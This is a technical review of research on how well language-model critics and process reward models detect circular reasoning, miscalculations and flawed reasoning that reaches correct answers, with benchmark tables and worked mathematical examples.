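Few studies directly measure how well critics detect circular reasoning. PRMBench provides the clearest measurement, and circular logic was one of its hardest categories, but a model inserted the circular steps into correct solutions. The main scores in *AdvancedMathBench* combine all kinds of invalid proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues and *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) list circular reasoning among the errors in model-written proofs, but they don't report separate detection rates for it. Human graders in *QEDBENCH* consistently penalised it.

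The model judge in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* was mostly accurate but tended to be too strict. It rejected one proof for using a theorem that the problem didn't mention but also didn't rule out. A critic this strict about permitted assumptions might catch the circularity in the sin x / x argument, but it might also reject the argument in a course where the derivative is a permitted fact.

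*Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from testing models on sets of statements whose truth depends on one another in a circle. For example, let A be the sentence "B is true" and B the sentence "A is true". Both could be true or both false, so there is no contradiction, but nothing settles which. The models answered 32% of the circular problems correctly, compared with 72% of matched problems that did have a settled answer. They also called the circular sets inconsistent 31 percentage points more often. A critic with the same tendency could mistake a circle in a proof for a contradiction, though checking a proof is a different task from judging these sets.

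## Arithmetic and algebra errors that look plausible

Even strong step-level critics miss faulty calculations, as GPT-5.5 did in *AdvancedMathBench*. These should be among the easiest errors to catch, because a critic can check a calculation by redoing it. A likely reason for the misses is that critics often read a calculation without redoing it.

### Why a wrong result can pass a reading

Suppose a step claims that 37 × 48 = 1,786. The size looks right because 40 × 50 = 2,000, and the last digit is right because 7 × 8 = 56. Someone who checks only these two things will accept the step. But 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 8 = 296, which add up to 1,776. The claimed result is 10 too high, as it would be if the solver had carried one ten too many.

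An algebraic slip can have the right form in the same way, as the false derivative −4/x did in the earlier example.

An ordinary PRM scores each step without writing out any working, so it has little opportunity to redo a calculation. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares two critics built from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One was trained on about 712,000 step labels and scored steps directly. The other, ThinkPRM, was trained on only about 8,000 labels and wrote out its reasoning about each step before judging it. ThinkPRM did better on ProcessBench despite having far fewer labels. It was 15 F1 points ahead on 200 of the Omni-MATH solutions, where the researchers also made it recheck its own verdicts. Writing out the reasoning evidently helps, but the comparison covers every kind of error, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from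 redoing calculations.

### Which critics miss computational errors

LSR-Ben, which Sun and colleagues first released in May 2026 as GR-Ben, sorts natural errors by type. Its science problems come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice questions, and its logic problems from five other collections. Fifteen models wrote the solutions. Three annotators marked the first error in each solution, its type and the reason it was wrong. When they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could revise or defend their verdicts. The researchers discarded about 15% of the material, including solutions on which no two annotators agreed.

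Computational errors are miscalculations, and logical errors are conclusions that don't follow. Knowledge errors rely on a false claim from outside the problem, while factual errors contradict the problem itself. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions in which a critic accepted every valid step before the first error and then missed the error. Sun and colleagues ran the prompted critics with thinking turned off.

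| Critic | Knowledge | Factual | Computational | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four PRMs | 67.2 | 51.2 | 54.7 | 50.5 |
| Average of four prompted critics | 28.9 | 22.1 | 36.3 | 25.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 54.7 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.5 | 10.8 | 43.2 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.9 | 20.5 | 28.4 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 | 28.1 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that PRMs are worst at knowledge errors and that prompted critics tend to be worst at computational ones. The averages support this, but PRMs miss more computational errors than prompted critics do. The result for prompted critics depends on Kimi-K2 and GPT-5.5. Gemini missed more knowledge errors than computational ones, and DeepSeek missed computational errors less often than any other type. The sample is also fairly small, with about 150 computational errors, more than half of them in chemistry.

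GPT-5.5 misses computational errors more often than the table suggests. In 34.5% of the solutions with a computational error, it flagged an earlier, valid step, so those solutions could not count as misses. In the rest, it missed the error about two-thirds of the time. The same calculation for knowledge errors gives a miss rate of about a quarter.

Sun and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two kinds of critic. One possibility is that prompted critics know a great deal but don't work through the numbers when thinking is off, while PRMs trained on mathematics know too little science.

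Training only on mathematics doesn't explain well why PRMs miss knowledge errors. If it did, VersaPRM, which was also trained on other subjects, should miss fewer of them. It missed 76%, compared with 79% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and 73% for Universal-PRM-7B, both trained on mathematics. Each figure excludes solutions in which that PRM flagged an earlier step.

The evidence on prompted critics is mixed. Sun and colleagues ran seven of them with thinking on and off, but didn't report those results by error type. Comparing chemistry with biology is a rough substitute, because 46.5% of the errors in chemistry are computational, while in biology only 4.7% are and knowledge errors are the largest group. Thinking raised the F1 scores of four small open Qwen3-family models by an average of 12.6 points in chemistry and 2.9 in biology, as the explanation predicts. But GPT-5.5, which had so much trouble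 with computational errors, gained less in chemistry (8.4 points) than in biology (10.8).

DeepSeek's low miss rate shows that a critic can catch most computational errors with thinking off. The prompt asked for a step-by-step critique, so a critic could still write out calculations in its answer, and some may have done this more than others.

### Ways to redo a calculation

A critic can recalculate by hand, in its own written reasoning. QwQ-32B-Preview did this when it tested the false cosine identity at 30°. The danger is that the critic's own arithmetic may be wrong. Khalifa and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B checked a solution that evaluates

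x = 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + …)))).

The pattern repeats after two levels, so x = 1 + 1/(1 + 2/x). Multiplying both sides by 1 + 2/x gives x + 2 = 2 + 2/x. Therefore x² = 2, and since x is positive, x = √2, or about 1.414.

A multiplication error in the solution introduced an extra term. The critic found the faulty step and correctly derived √2. It then evaluated the fraction numerically as a further check, got about 2.414, and treated its algebra as possibly wrong, switching back and forth between the two values. A correct numerical check would have confirmed √2. Starting with x = 1 and repeatedly applying the formula gives 1.333, 1.4 and 1.412, which approach 1.414.

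Running code removes most slips of this kind, because a program does arithmetic reliably. The critic still has to write a correct program, and rounding can hide a small difference between two results.

A computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas exactly, can differentiate 4/x or expand a product without substituting numbers, so it can confirm an identity for all values at once. But the critic has to watch for lost conditions. Such a system will typically simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1, although the original expression is undefined at x = 1.

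The cheapest method is to substitute numbers into both sides of a claimed identity and compare the results.

### How far to trust a substitution

Suppose a solution expands a cube as

(a + b)³ = a³ + 3a²b + 3ab + b³.

The third term in the expansion of (a + b)³ should be 3ab². At a = b = 1, both sides equal 8, so the false expansion passes this check. At a = 1 and b = 2, the left side is 27 and the right side is 1 + 6 + 6 + 8 = 21, which proves that the expansion is wrong.

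Subtracting the false expansion from the correct one shows why the first test failed. The difference is

3ab² − 3ab = 3ab(b − 1),

which is 0 whenever a = 0, b = 0 or b = 1. A critic that tries only 0s and 1s, the easiest numbers to work with, can never catch this error.

Choosing the numbers at random gives a guarantee, known as the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Take two polynomials that are not identical, and let d be the degree of their difference. Pick a value for each variable independently from a finite set S of numbers, with every member equally likely. Then

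probability that the false identity passes ≤ d/|S|,

where |S| is the number of members in S.

With one variable, this holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. With more variables, one can count the roots one variable at a time. In the example, the difference is a · 3b(b − 1). At most two values of b make 3b(b − 1) zero, which happens with probability at most 2/|S|. For any other b, the difference is zero only when a = 0, which adds at most 1/|S|. The total is at most 3/|S|, as expected for a polynomial of degree 3.

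If S contains the whole numbers from 0 to 99, the bound is 3%. The exact figure is 2.98%, because the two sides are equal for 298 of the 10,000 possible pairs. Two independent tests reduce the chance of missing the error to under 0.1%. If S contains only 0 and 1, the bound is 3/2, which guarantees nothing. In that case, all four possible pairs pass the test.

The bound applies only to polynomials and exact arithmetic. For example, the false identity √(x²) = x holds at every positive number and fails at every negative one, so a critic that samples only positive numbers will always accept it. The probability that an identity is false after passing the check also depends on how often the solver writes false identities, so the bound alone doesn't give that probability.

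Substitution can also locate an error. If a solution simplifies an expression over several lines, the critic can evaluate every line at the same random values. The first line whose value differs from that of the line before it contains a mistake.

### Solutions that include code

Some solutions include their own computations, which a critic must also check. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared critics on four scientific benchmarks, separating steps that called an external tool from steps that didn't. GPT-5-Mini came close to the researchers' own PRM on steps without tool calls but did much worse on steps with them. The PRM had the advantage of training data prepared for this purpose. Still, the result suggests that a general model's ability to judge written reasoning doesn't carry over fully to steps that rely on a program.

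The Ramanujan Challenge tested critics on much harder material. Most of its ten research-level number theory problems asked for a proof of an exact formula involving a constant such as π. The organisers had unpublished proofs for eight, and the other two were open conjectures. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) report 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code.

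To evaluate them, the researchers built a pipeline with four stages:

1. Scripts run the Python code and record its output. They also build any code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every inference of a proof, and look for commands that let the author skip one.
2. A language model summarises the written proof and lists its problems. A separate call does the same for the code. Neither call sees the other's material, so the description of the proof can't influence the reading of the code.
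3. Another call compares the two summaries and lists any conflicts, such as a numerical check where the proof needs an exact one.
4. A critic receives these results with the submission and rates the proof and the code separately as correct, partial or having major issues.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each rated 137 submissions to the eight main problems, with and without the pipeline. Both versions had similar spending limits. The table shows the combined results, measured against the experts' verdicts, as percentages of all verdicts.

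| | Proof, without pipeline | Proof, with pipeline | Code, without pipeline | Code, with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with experts | 66.2 | 63.3 | 54.2 | 63.3 |
| More lenient than experts | 20.0 | 18.7 | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Stricter than experts | 13.9 | 18.0 | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| Flawed work rated correct | 7.1 | 4.9 | 23.6 | 11.7 |

The pipeline helped the critics judge code. Without it, they agreed with the experts no more often than a critic that always answered "partial". The pipeline cut the share of flawed code they accepted as correct from about 30% to 15%. Most of this improvement came from code the experts had rated partial, often because it checked only some of what the proof needed. The critics mainly got better at noticing incomplete checks, which is different from catching faulty arithmetic.

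For written proofs, the pipeline made the critics stricter but not more accurate. They rated nine fewer flawed proofs "correct" but marked down twelve more correct ones, raising the share of correct proofs marked down from 28.4% to 35.8%. Agreement with the experts fell for all three models.

The prompts may partly explain the extra false alarms. The prompt for summarising code tells the model to say plainly if it finds no deficiency and not to invent one. The prompt for summarising written proofs asks for a list of problems without this instruction. A critic given a list of supposed problems may be more likely to mark the proof down, even though its own prompt warns that the summaries may be wrong.

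It is also unclear which part of the pipeline helped with code, because Sorani and colleagues didn't test its parts separately. They didn't compare critics that could run code with critics that couldn't either, since the system prompts describe a computer with mathematical software and don't distinguish between the two conditions. The experiment therefore measures the value of a fixed procedure and its summaries more than the value of the tool.

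The experts' verdicts are another source of uncertainty. Only one person evaluated each part of a submission. Except when evaluating Lean code, the experts also read summaries by stronger models in the same pipeline, which may have biased their verdicts towards the pipeline's.

### Correct calculations that check the wrong thing

The final formulas in the main problems of the Ramanujan Challenge are true, so checking them numerically gives almost no evidence about whether a proof is correct. Among submissions with code, only 6% of those that relied on numerical checks had a correct written proof, compared with 52% of those that relied on symbolic computation. Participants chose their own tools, so the type of check may not have caused the difference, but the figures still show that a formula can often pass a numerical check when its proof is bad.

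Sorani and colleagues warn the model that reviews code about programs that run cleanly but verify "something weaker than claimed". The faults they list include hard-coded expected values, tests that assert nothing, and calculations with too few digits. A critic that runs its own code can make the same mistakes.

A solution can also compute the wrong quantity correctly. Suppose a car travels 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h, and a solution gives its average speed as (30 + 60)/2 = 45 km/h. A critic that checks the arithmetic will find it correct. But the trip covers 120 km in 3 hours, so the average speed is 40 km/h. To find the mistake, the critic has to check the calculation against the definition of average speed.

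The same thing happens when a critic copies the solution's set-up. In the earlier minimum problem, the solver wrote the derivative of x + 4/x as 1 − 4/x. A critic that enters 1 − 4/x = 0 into a computer algebra system will get x = 4, as the solution does, because the software correctly solves the wrong equation. If the critic enters the original expression and has the software differentiate it, the result is 1 − 4/x², and the error is obvious. A recalculation should therefore start from the problem or from a line the critic has already checked.

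A critic that starts from the problem can end up solving it from scratch instead of checking the solution. In 2025, Khalifa and colleagues found that reasoning models prompted as critics sometimes did this, and some of these attempts ended without a usable verdict. Even when the critic gives a verdict, a fresh solution only lets it compare final answers, so it can't locate an error and misses errors that leave the answer unchanged. If the critic's own solution is wrong, it may also reject a correct one.

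Other critics ran out of space or got stuck repeating themselves. One solution wrongly stated that (3x − 2)/(x − 2) involves division by zero at x = −2, where the denominator is −4. QwQ-32B-Preview began repeating a garbled version of the problem and never reached a verdict. Longer reasoning often accompanied failure. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B usually used fewer than 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) when it judged solutions correctly, but its wrong or missing verdicts were especially common at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens.

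Khalifa and colleagues reduced these problems with a small amount of training. They had QwQ-32B-Preview write critiques of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 that gave a verdict on every step, matched the human labels and weren't too long. Models trained on these critiques scored higher on ProcessBench's two hardest collections, and all except QwQ-32B-Preview produced fewer unusable verdicts. The required format probably helped, because a critic that has to judge every step can't replace the solution with its own. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some of the 1,000 critiques may have reached the right verdicts through faulty reasoning.

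## Wrong reasoning that reaches a correct answer

A miscalculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so anyone who knows the right answer can tell that something went wrong. Some faulty solutions still reach the right answer, and checking the answer doesn't reveal their errors.

### How a faulty argument can succeed

A solver can reach a correct answer by guessing a pattern from a few examples. Suppose every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same point inside the circle. One, two, three and four points divide the circle into 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. A solver who concludes that the number always doubles will correctly answer 16 for five points. For six points the same reasoning gives 32, but there are only 31 regions.

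Two errors can also cancel. Suppose a solution computes the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 by multiplying a count of 11 by an average of 5. The result, 55, is correct, but there are 10 numbers and their average is 5.5.

Sometimes the answer doesn't depend on the faulty step. A solver who miscalculates 37 × 48 as 1,786 will still correctly conclude that the product is even. Similarly, a solver can make an error on a multiple-choice question and still choose the right option, since many different values can lead to the same option.

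A model may also produce the answer from memorized data, or by some process it doesn't write down, and then generate an argument for it. That argument can contain almost any error without affecting the answer.

### How common it is

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called IneqMath, with 200 new olympiad-level test problems by medallists. Each problem asks for the best constant in an inequality or for the relation between two expressions, so it has a definite answer. One language-model judge checks that answer, and four others each look for a single fault in the reasoning:

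- a general claim based only on examples
- a gap
- an approximation, such as 1.414 for √2, that affects the derivation
- a miscalculation

A solution counts as fully correct only if it passes all five judges. The 29 models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, got 43.0% of the answers right on average, but only 5.0% of their solutions were fully correct. At least one judge therefore rejected the reasoning behind 88% of the right answers. Grok 3 mini had the most right answers (71.5%), yet only 6.0% of its solutions were fully correct. OpenAI's o3 had fewer right answers (37.0%), but the reasoning behind more than half of them passed, so 21.0% of its solutions were fully correct.

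The judges found gaps in 85.0% of all solutions, claims based on examples in 59.7%, improper approximations in 26.9% and miscalculations in 6.8%. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Since gaps were common, much of the rejected reasoning may have been incomplete rather than false.

The judges also make mistakes. On hand-labelled solutions, three of the four matched the human labels 91% to 96% of the time, but the calculation judge matched only 71%, and one wrongful rejection is enough to fail a solution. The models were limited to 10,000 tokens, and with a higher limit, o3's share of fully correct solutions rose to about 31%.

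For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two open reasoning models from early 2025. On 146 competition problems with definite answers, the models got 117 right (80.1%), but only 58 of those 117 solutions (49.6%) had sound reasoning. None of the 13 solutions with right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning.

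In the study's sample from OpenMathReasoning, a collection that developers use for training, 42.3% of the solutions with right answers had flawed reasoning, according to the results table. The introduction gives the flawed share as 57.7%, but the table lists that figure as the share with sound reasoning. The table's figure is consistent with the overall total.

In the more recent *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), human annotators checked various models' answers to 2,500 science, engineering and mathematics questions and found that 17.0% had a correct result but a flawed derivation. The equivalent shares of all solutions are 38.0% for IneqMath and 40.4% for Guo and colleagues' problems. Newer models may partly explain the lower figure, but the questions were also different, and IneqMath's judges penalised every gap they found.

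### Checking each step for particular faults

Guo and colleagues also built a critic called ParaStepVerifier, which checks each step in a separate model call. Each call includes the whole solution, but the model judges whether that one step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The prompt tells the model to look for guessing, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities and other logical fallacies. The solution passes only if every step passes.

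The table shows how much the list of faults and the separate calls each contributed. F1 is the standard harmonic mean of precision and recall for detecting flawed solutions, not the ProcessBench version.

| Model used as critic | Plain prompt | With list of faults | With separate calls | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
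| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 77.1 | 71.6 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 83.4 |

The list helped every critic. For Gemini it accounted for nearly all the improvement, and separate calls without the list made the result slightly worse. These F1 scores are also inflated because so many of the solutions were flawed. On the 146 problems with definite answers, a critic that rejected every solution would have an F1 of 75.2.

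### How outcome labels teach a critic to accept it

Outcome labelling counts a solution as correct if it reaches the correct final answer, even if its reasoning is wrong. Monte Carlo labelling applies the same idea to individual steps. A model writes several continuations from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many of them reach the known answer.

If k of N continuations succeed, the soft label is k/N. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

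Suppose a solution to the earlier problem of minimising x + 4/x wrongly gives the derivative as 1 − 4/x. A model then continues from that line eight times. Six continuations correct the derivative or switch to another method, and reach the right answer, 4. The other two use the wrong derivative and get 5. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75, and the hard label is 1, the same as for a valid step. A PRM that learned the soft label would also accept the step if its threshold were 0.5.

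The label measures whether the model can still reach the answer from this point, not whether the step is correct. A strong model makes this problem worse because it is better at recovering from mistakes in the steps it is given.

More continuations don't necessarily help either. If each one succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that the hard label is 1 is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose a step is labelled valid if at least one continuation from it reaches the correct answer. If each continuation from a false step has a 20% chance of doing so, the step will be labelled valid 59% of the time with four continuations and 83% of the time with eight. Valid steps can be mislabelled too. If a problem is so hard that the model solves it only 5% of the time from a valid step, all eight continuations will fail 66% of the time, and the step will be labelled false.

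### From Math-Shepherd to the Qwen report

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the hard and soft labels described above in *Math-Shepherd*. They used eight continuations per step to label about 440,000 solutions, and trained their PRMs on the hard labels. To test the method, they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four continuations per step from a large model, the hard labels were 86% accurate. As the number of continuations rose, accuracy fell, which they attributed to more false steps getting a positive label, as the formula predicts. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels, but PRMs trained on either kind performed about equally well.

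Other developers adopted the approach. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) lists MiPS and OmegaPRM, both from 2024, among the methods that use it. OmegaPRM saves computation by finding the first error with a binary search. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trained a PRM on soft labels for about 200,000 solutions. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) applied both kinds of label to a model whose intermediate steps are lists of numbers instead of text, so a person couldn't simply read and label them.

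To test how well these labels work, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The table gives each PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench, its results on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, and how often it picked a right answer from eight attempts, averaged over seven other tests. All figures except F1 are percentages.

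| Source of labels | Average F1 | Omni-MATH errors located | Omni-MATH sound solutions passed | Right answer picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 28.9 | 4.0 | 95.0 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 40.1 | 12.1 | 54.4 | 65.9 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 46.5 | 22.3 | 95.4 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 64.9 |

The fairest comparison is between the middle two rows, which use the same 860,000 solutions. The Monte Carlo PRM found about half as many of the errors on Omni-MATH as the other model and raised far more false alarms. This fits the calculation above, in which hard problems produce wrong labels in both directions. Human labels did best even though PRM800K has less than a third as many solutions.

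The Qwen Monte Carlo PRM did best at picking answers (last column), which would lead a developer to the opposite conclusion. But the differences are small, and choosing the most common of the eight answers did slightly better than any of the PRMs, at 66.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also looked separately at the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a faulty step. There are only 7 of these among the 400 grade-school solutions but 259 among the 1,000 from Omni-MATH. On those 259, the PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels located 1.2% of the errors, and the one trained on human labels located 28.2%. The second PRM's greater overall accuracy at finding errors explains only part of this difference. It located 29.8% of all Omni-MATH errors, so it did almost as well when the answer was right. The first located 4.0% of all Omni-MATH errors, more than three times its rate when the answer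 was right.

Some process reward models (PRMs) seem to have learned to score the answer more than the steps. Four of the PRMs tested each gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

Requiring more successful continuations didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and results got worse as the threshold rose. A strict threshold would reject the false derivative, but it would also reject many valid steps from which the solution is hard to finish.

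The fix was a consensus filter, in which a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also checks every step. A solution stays in the training data only if the model's labels match the Monte Carlo labels on where the error is, or that there isn't one. In the main test, the filter kept about 40% of the data. The PRM trained on that data did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the language model's labels.

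The filter therefore made training more efficient, but the Monte Carlo labels improved accuracy little over the judge's labels alone. The filter also removes disputed solutions instead of correcting them. If the judge marks the false derivative as wrong and the Monte Carlo label marks it as correct, the example is left out of the PRM's training data. If both mark it as correct, the example stays in with a false label.

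Even so, the two PRMs that the team released after training on filtered data largely lacked this weakness. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located 64.5% of the errors in solutions that reached correct answers, almost the same as its 64.8% rate for all errors.

### Testing verifiers on lucky answers

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, February 2026) illustrates the problem with a solver who uses the formula for a circle's circumference, 2πr, to find its area. The answer is correct for a radius of 2 because both formulas give 4π. The paper's benchmark has 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. Eighteen experts labelled each solution twice, once for the final answer and once for whether a sound derivation supports it.

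The researchers wanted solutions that were hard to judge, so they had GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, assess each candidate eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. The table shows how often eight verifiers correctly judged the solutions that had a correct answer but a flawed derivation.

| Verifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| CompassVerifier | 4.7 |
| Tencent-Qwen-7B-RLVR | 8.9 |
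| SCI-Verifier | 9.1 |
| xVerify-9B-C | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.9 |

The first four are specialised verifiers, which developers build mainly to compare final answers, so their low scores are unsurprising. The general models were told to check the derivation, but also to presume it correct unless they found a fundamental error. GPT-OSS-120B's score partly reflects how the solutions were selected, since the set contains only those on which it had been inconsistent.

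A good overall score can hide this weakness. GPT-OSS-120B judged 81.6% of the full set correctly, but fewer than half of the lucky answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro (88.6%) and GPT-5 (88.1%) scored highest on the full set, but they were not among the eight models tested on lucky answers alone.

An imperfect check of a model's reasoning can still be useful in training. Wang, Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of each of two Qwen3 base models. They rewarded one version for any correct answer, and the other only when GPT-OSS-120B also accepted the derivation. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the second rule raised accuracy from 28.9% to 37.1% on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, and from 21.6% to 30.7% on the 2025 one. Its average over seven tests rose from 43.2% to 47.1%, and the smaller model's rose from 37.1% to 41.7%. However, the larger model's score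 on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

Verifiers that scored higher on the benchmark also tended to produce better models, with R² above 0.92 for both model sizes. But this correlation is based on only five verifiers, and the better ones may have helped for other reasons, such as checking answers more accurately. All seven tests score final answers, so the results don't show whether the trained models reasoned more soundly.

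### When the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning

Rewarding correct answers can also leave the written reasoning with little effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way and measured how their reasoning changed.

Their first measure, causal importance, cuts the reasoning short after k of its T tokens and makes the model answer at once. Let pₖ be the probability it then gives to its original answer, and p_T the probability after the full reasoning. The score is

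(1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where the sum runs over every cut-off point k, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. A score near 0 means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning.

The second measure is sufficiency. Another model receives the reasoning, minus the answer, once with the question and once without it. If the model reaches the same answer both times, the reasoning counts as sufficient.

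The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. On those tasks, the model seems to have added reasoning to an answer it could find without any.

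This matters for critics because an error in such an argument doesn't make the answer worse, so an outcome reward doesn't train the model to fix it. However, neither measure tests whether the steps are correct, and the models were much smaller than current leading ones.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight tasks with low scores, they first trained the model on worked explanations by o3-mini. With 64 explanations, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them, and sufficiency ended at about 0.65, compared with under 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also generally improved both, while accuracy stayed about the same.

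### The case for outcome labels

Outcome labels can produce useful PRMs without the cost of human annotation. *Math-Shepherd* used them to build a training set four times the size of PRM800K, and its PRM picked correct answers to MATH problems more often than one trained on PRM800K. The paper attributes this to the larger dataset and to a difference in who wrote the solutions, since PRM800K's came from GPT-4 while the PRMs had to rank solutions by other models. Using the *Math-Shepherd* PRM's scores as rewards also raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

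These results support using outcome labels to get more right answers. They provide little evidence about whether the labels help find bad reasoning, because scoring only the final answer doesn't penalize a PRM for approving flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

A right answer makes sound reasoning more likely but doesn't prove it, so it is much weaker evidence than a wrong answer, which proves that there is an error somewhere. In Guo and colleagues' data, 39.7% of all solutions were sound, compared with 49.6% of those with right answers, a difference of only about ten percentage points.

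The argument holds up best for easy problems, where lucky answers are rarer and a model can usually finish from a valid step. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels had an F1 of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, the Monte Carlo PRM scored 19.8 and the human-label PRM scored 44.3.

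## How knowing the answer changes a critic's verdict

Outcome labels make a PRM depend on the final answer during training. A prompted critic can depend on it just as heavily if its prompt includes a reference answer. This is easy to do because people who test critics usually have the answers. For example, the earlier solution differentiated 4/x as −4/x and gave 5 as the least value of x + 4/x. A critic given the correct answer, 4, can reject this solution without checking any of the steps. The verdict would be right, but it wouldn't show that the critic can spot a wrong derivative.

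### Eight critics with and without the answer

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing the answer helps critics and where that help comes from. From the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, they chose 79 that needed several steps of reasoning and had one definite answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a solution in numbered steps to every question. The mistakes in the resulting 237 solutions are all the models' own.

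Each solution has two labels, one for whether its final answer is right and one for its first false step, if any. Of the 237 solutions, 130 have a right answer and no error, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a right answer despite an error. The labelling rule covers false statements but not plausible claims that lack support, so the results don't extend to gaps and omissions.

Eight critics, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, judged the solutions under several conditions. In one, they saw no reference answer. In another, they saw the correct answer labeled as unverified, with an instruction not to assume it was correct. In a third, they saw the same answer labeled as known to be correct, with a warning that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step. In the last, they gave a verdict without the answer, then saw it labeled as known to be correct and could revise their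 verdict.

| What the critic knew | Balanced accuracy | First error located (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.637 | 26.1 |
| Right answer, called unverified | 0.712 | 29.1 |
| Right answer, certified | 0.796 | 37.9 |
| Certified answer shown after a first verdict | 0.783 | 41.8 |

Certification seems to make the critics much better. With it, they flagged 83.6% of the flawed solutions, up from 61.9%, and passed 75.7% of the sound ones, up from 65.5%.

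The improvement in catching errors came entirely from solutions with wrong answers, where recall rose by 29.9 percentage points. Recall fell by 8.3 points on solutions that reached the right answer despite an error. The 95% interval for that change is −19.6 to +3.0, so certification may not have reduced recall on these solutions, but there is no sign that it improved it. All eight critics gained more recall on solutions with wrong answers than on flawed solutions with right answers.

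Among solutions with right answers, average balanced accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597. The critics correctly accepted more of the sound solutions in this group but also wrongly accepted more of the flawed ones.

Giving critics the answer also hid large differences between them. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B was close to guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 0.528, while Fable 5 reached 0.844. With the answer, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% of the solutions with wrong answers and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%, since a weak critic can compare two answers almost as well as a strong one.

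Even when the critics could tell from the answer that a solution was flawed, they often couldn't locate the error. Certification cut the share of flawed solutions they missed from 38.3% to 16.5%, but raised the share they flagged at a step after the first error from 20.9% to 34.7%. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the critics may have worked backwards from the conclusion, although the experiment can't confirm this.

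### A rule that never reads the reasoning

A very simple rule does better than the average critic with a certified answer. It flags a solution if its final answer differs from the reference answer and passes it otherwise. On this set, the rule catches all 83 solutions with wrong answers and none of the 24 hidden errors, or 83 of 107 flawed solutions. It also passes all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

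(83/107 + 130/130)/2 = (0.776 + 1)/2 = 0.888.

That also beats Fable 5's score without the answer, although the rule can't find a single false step.

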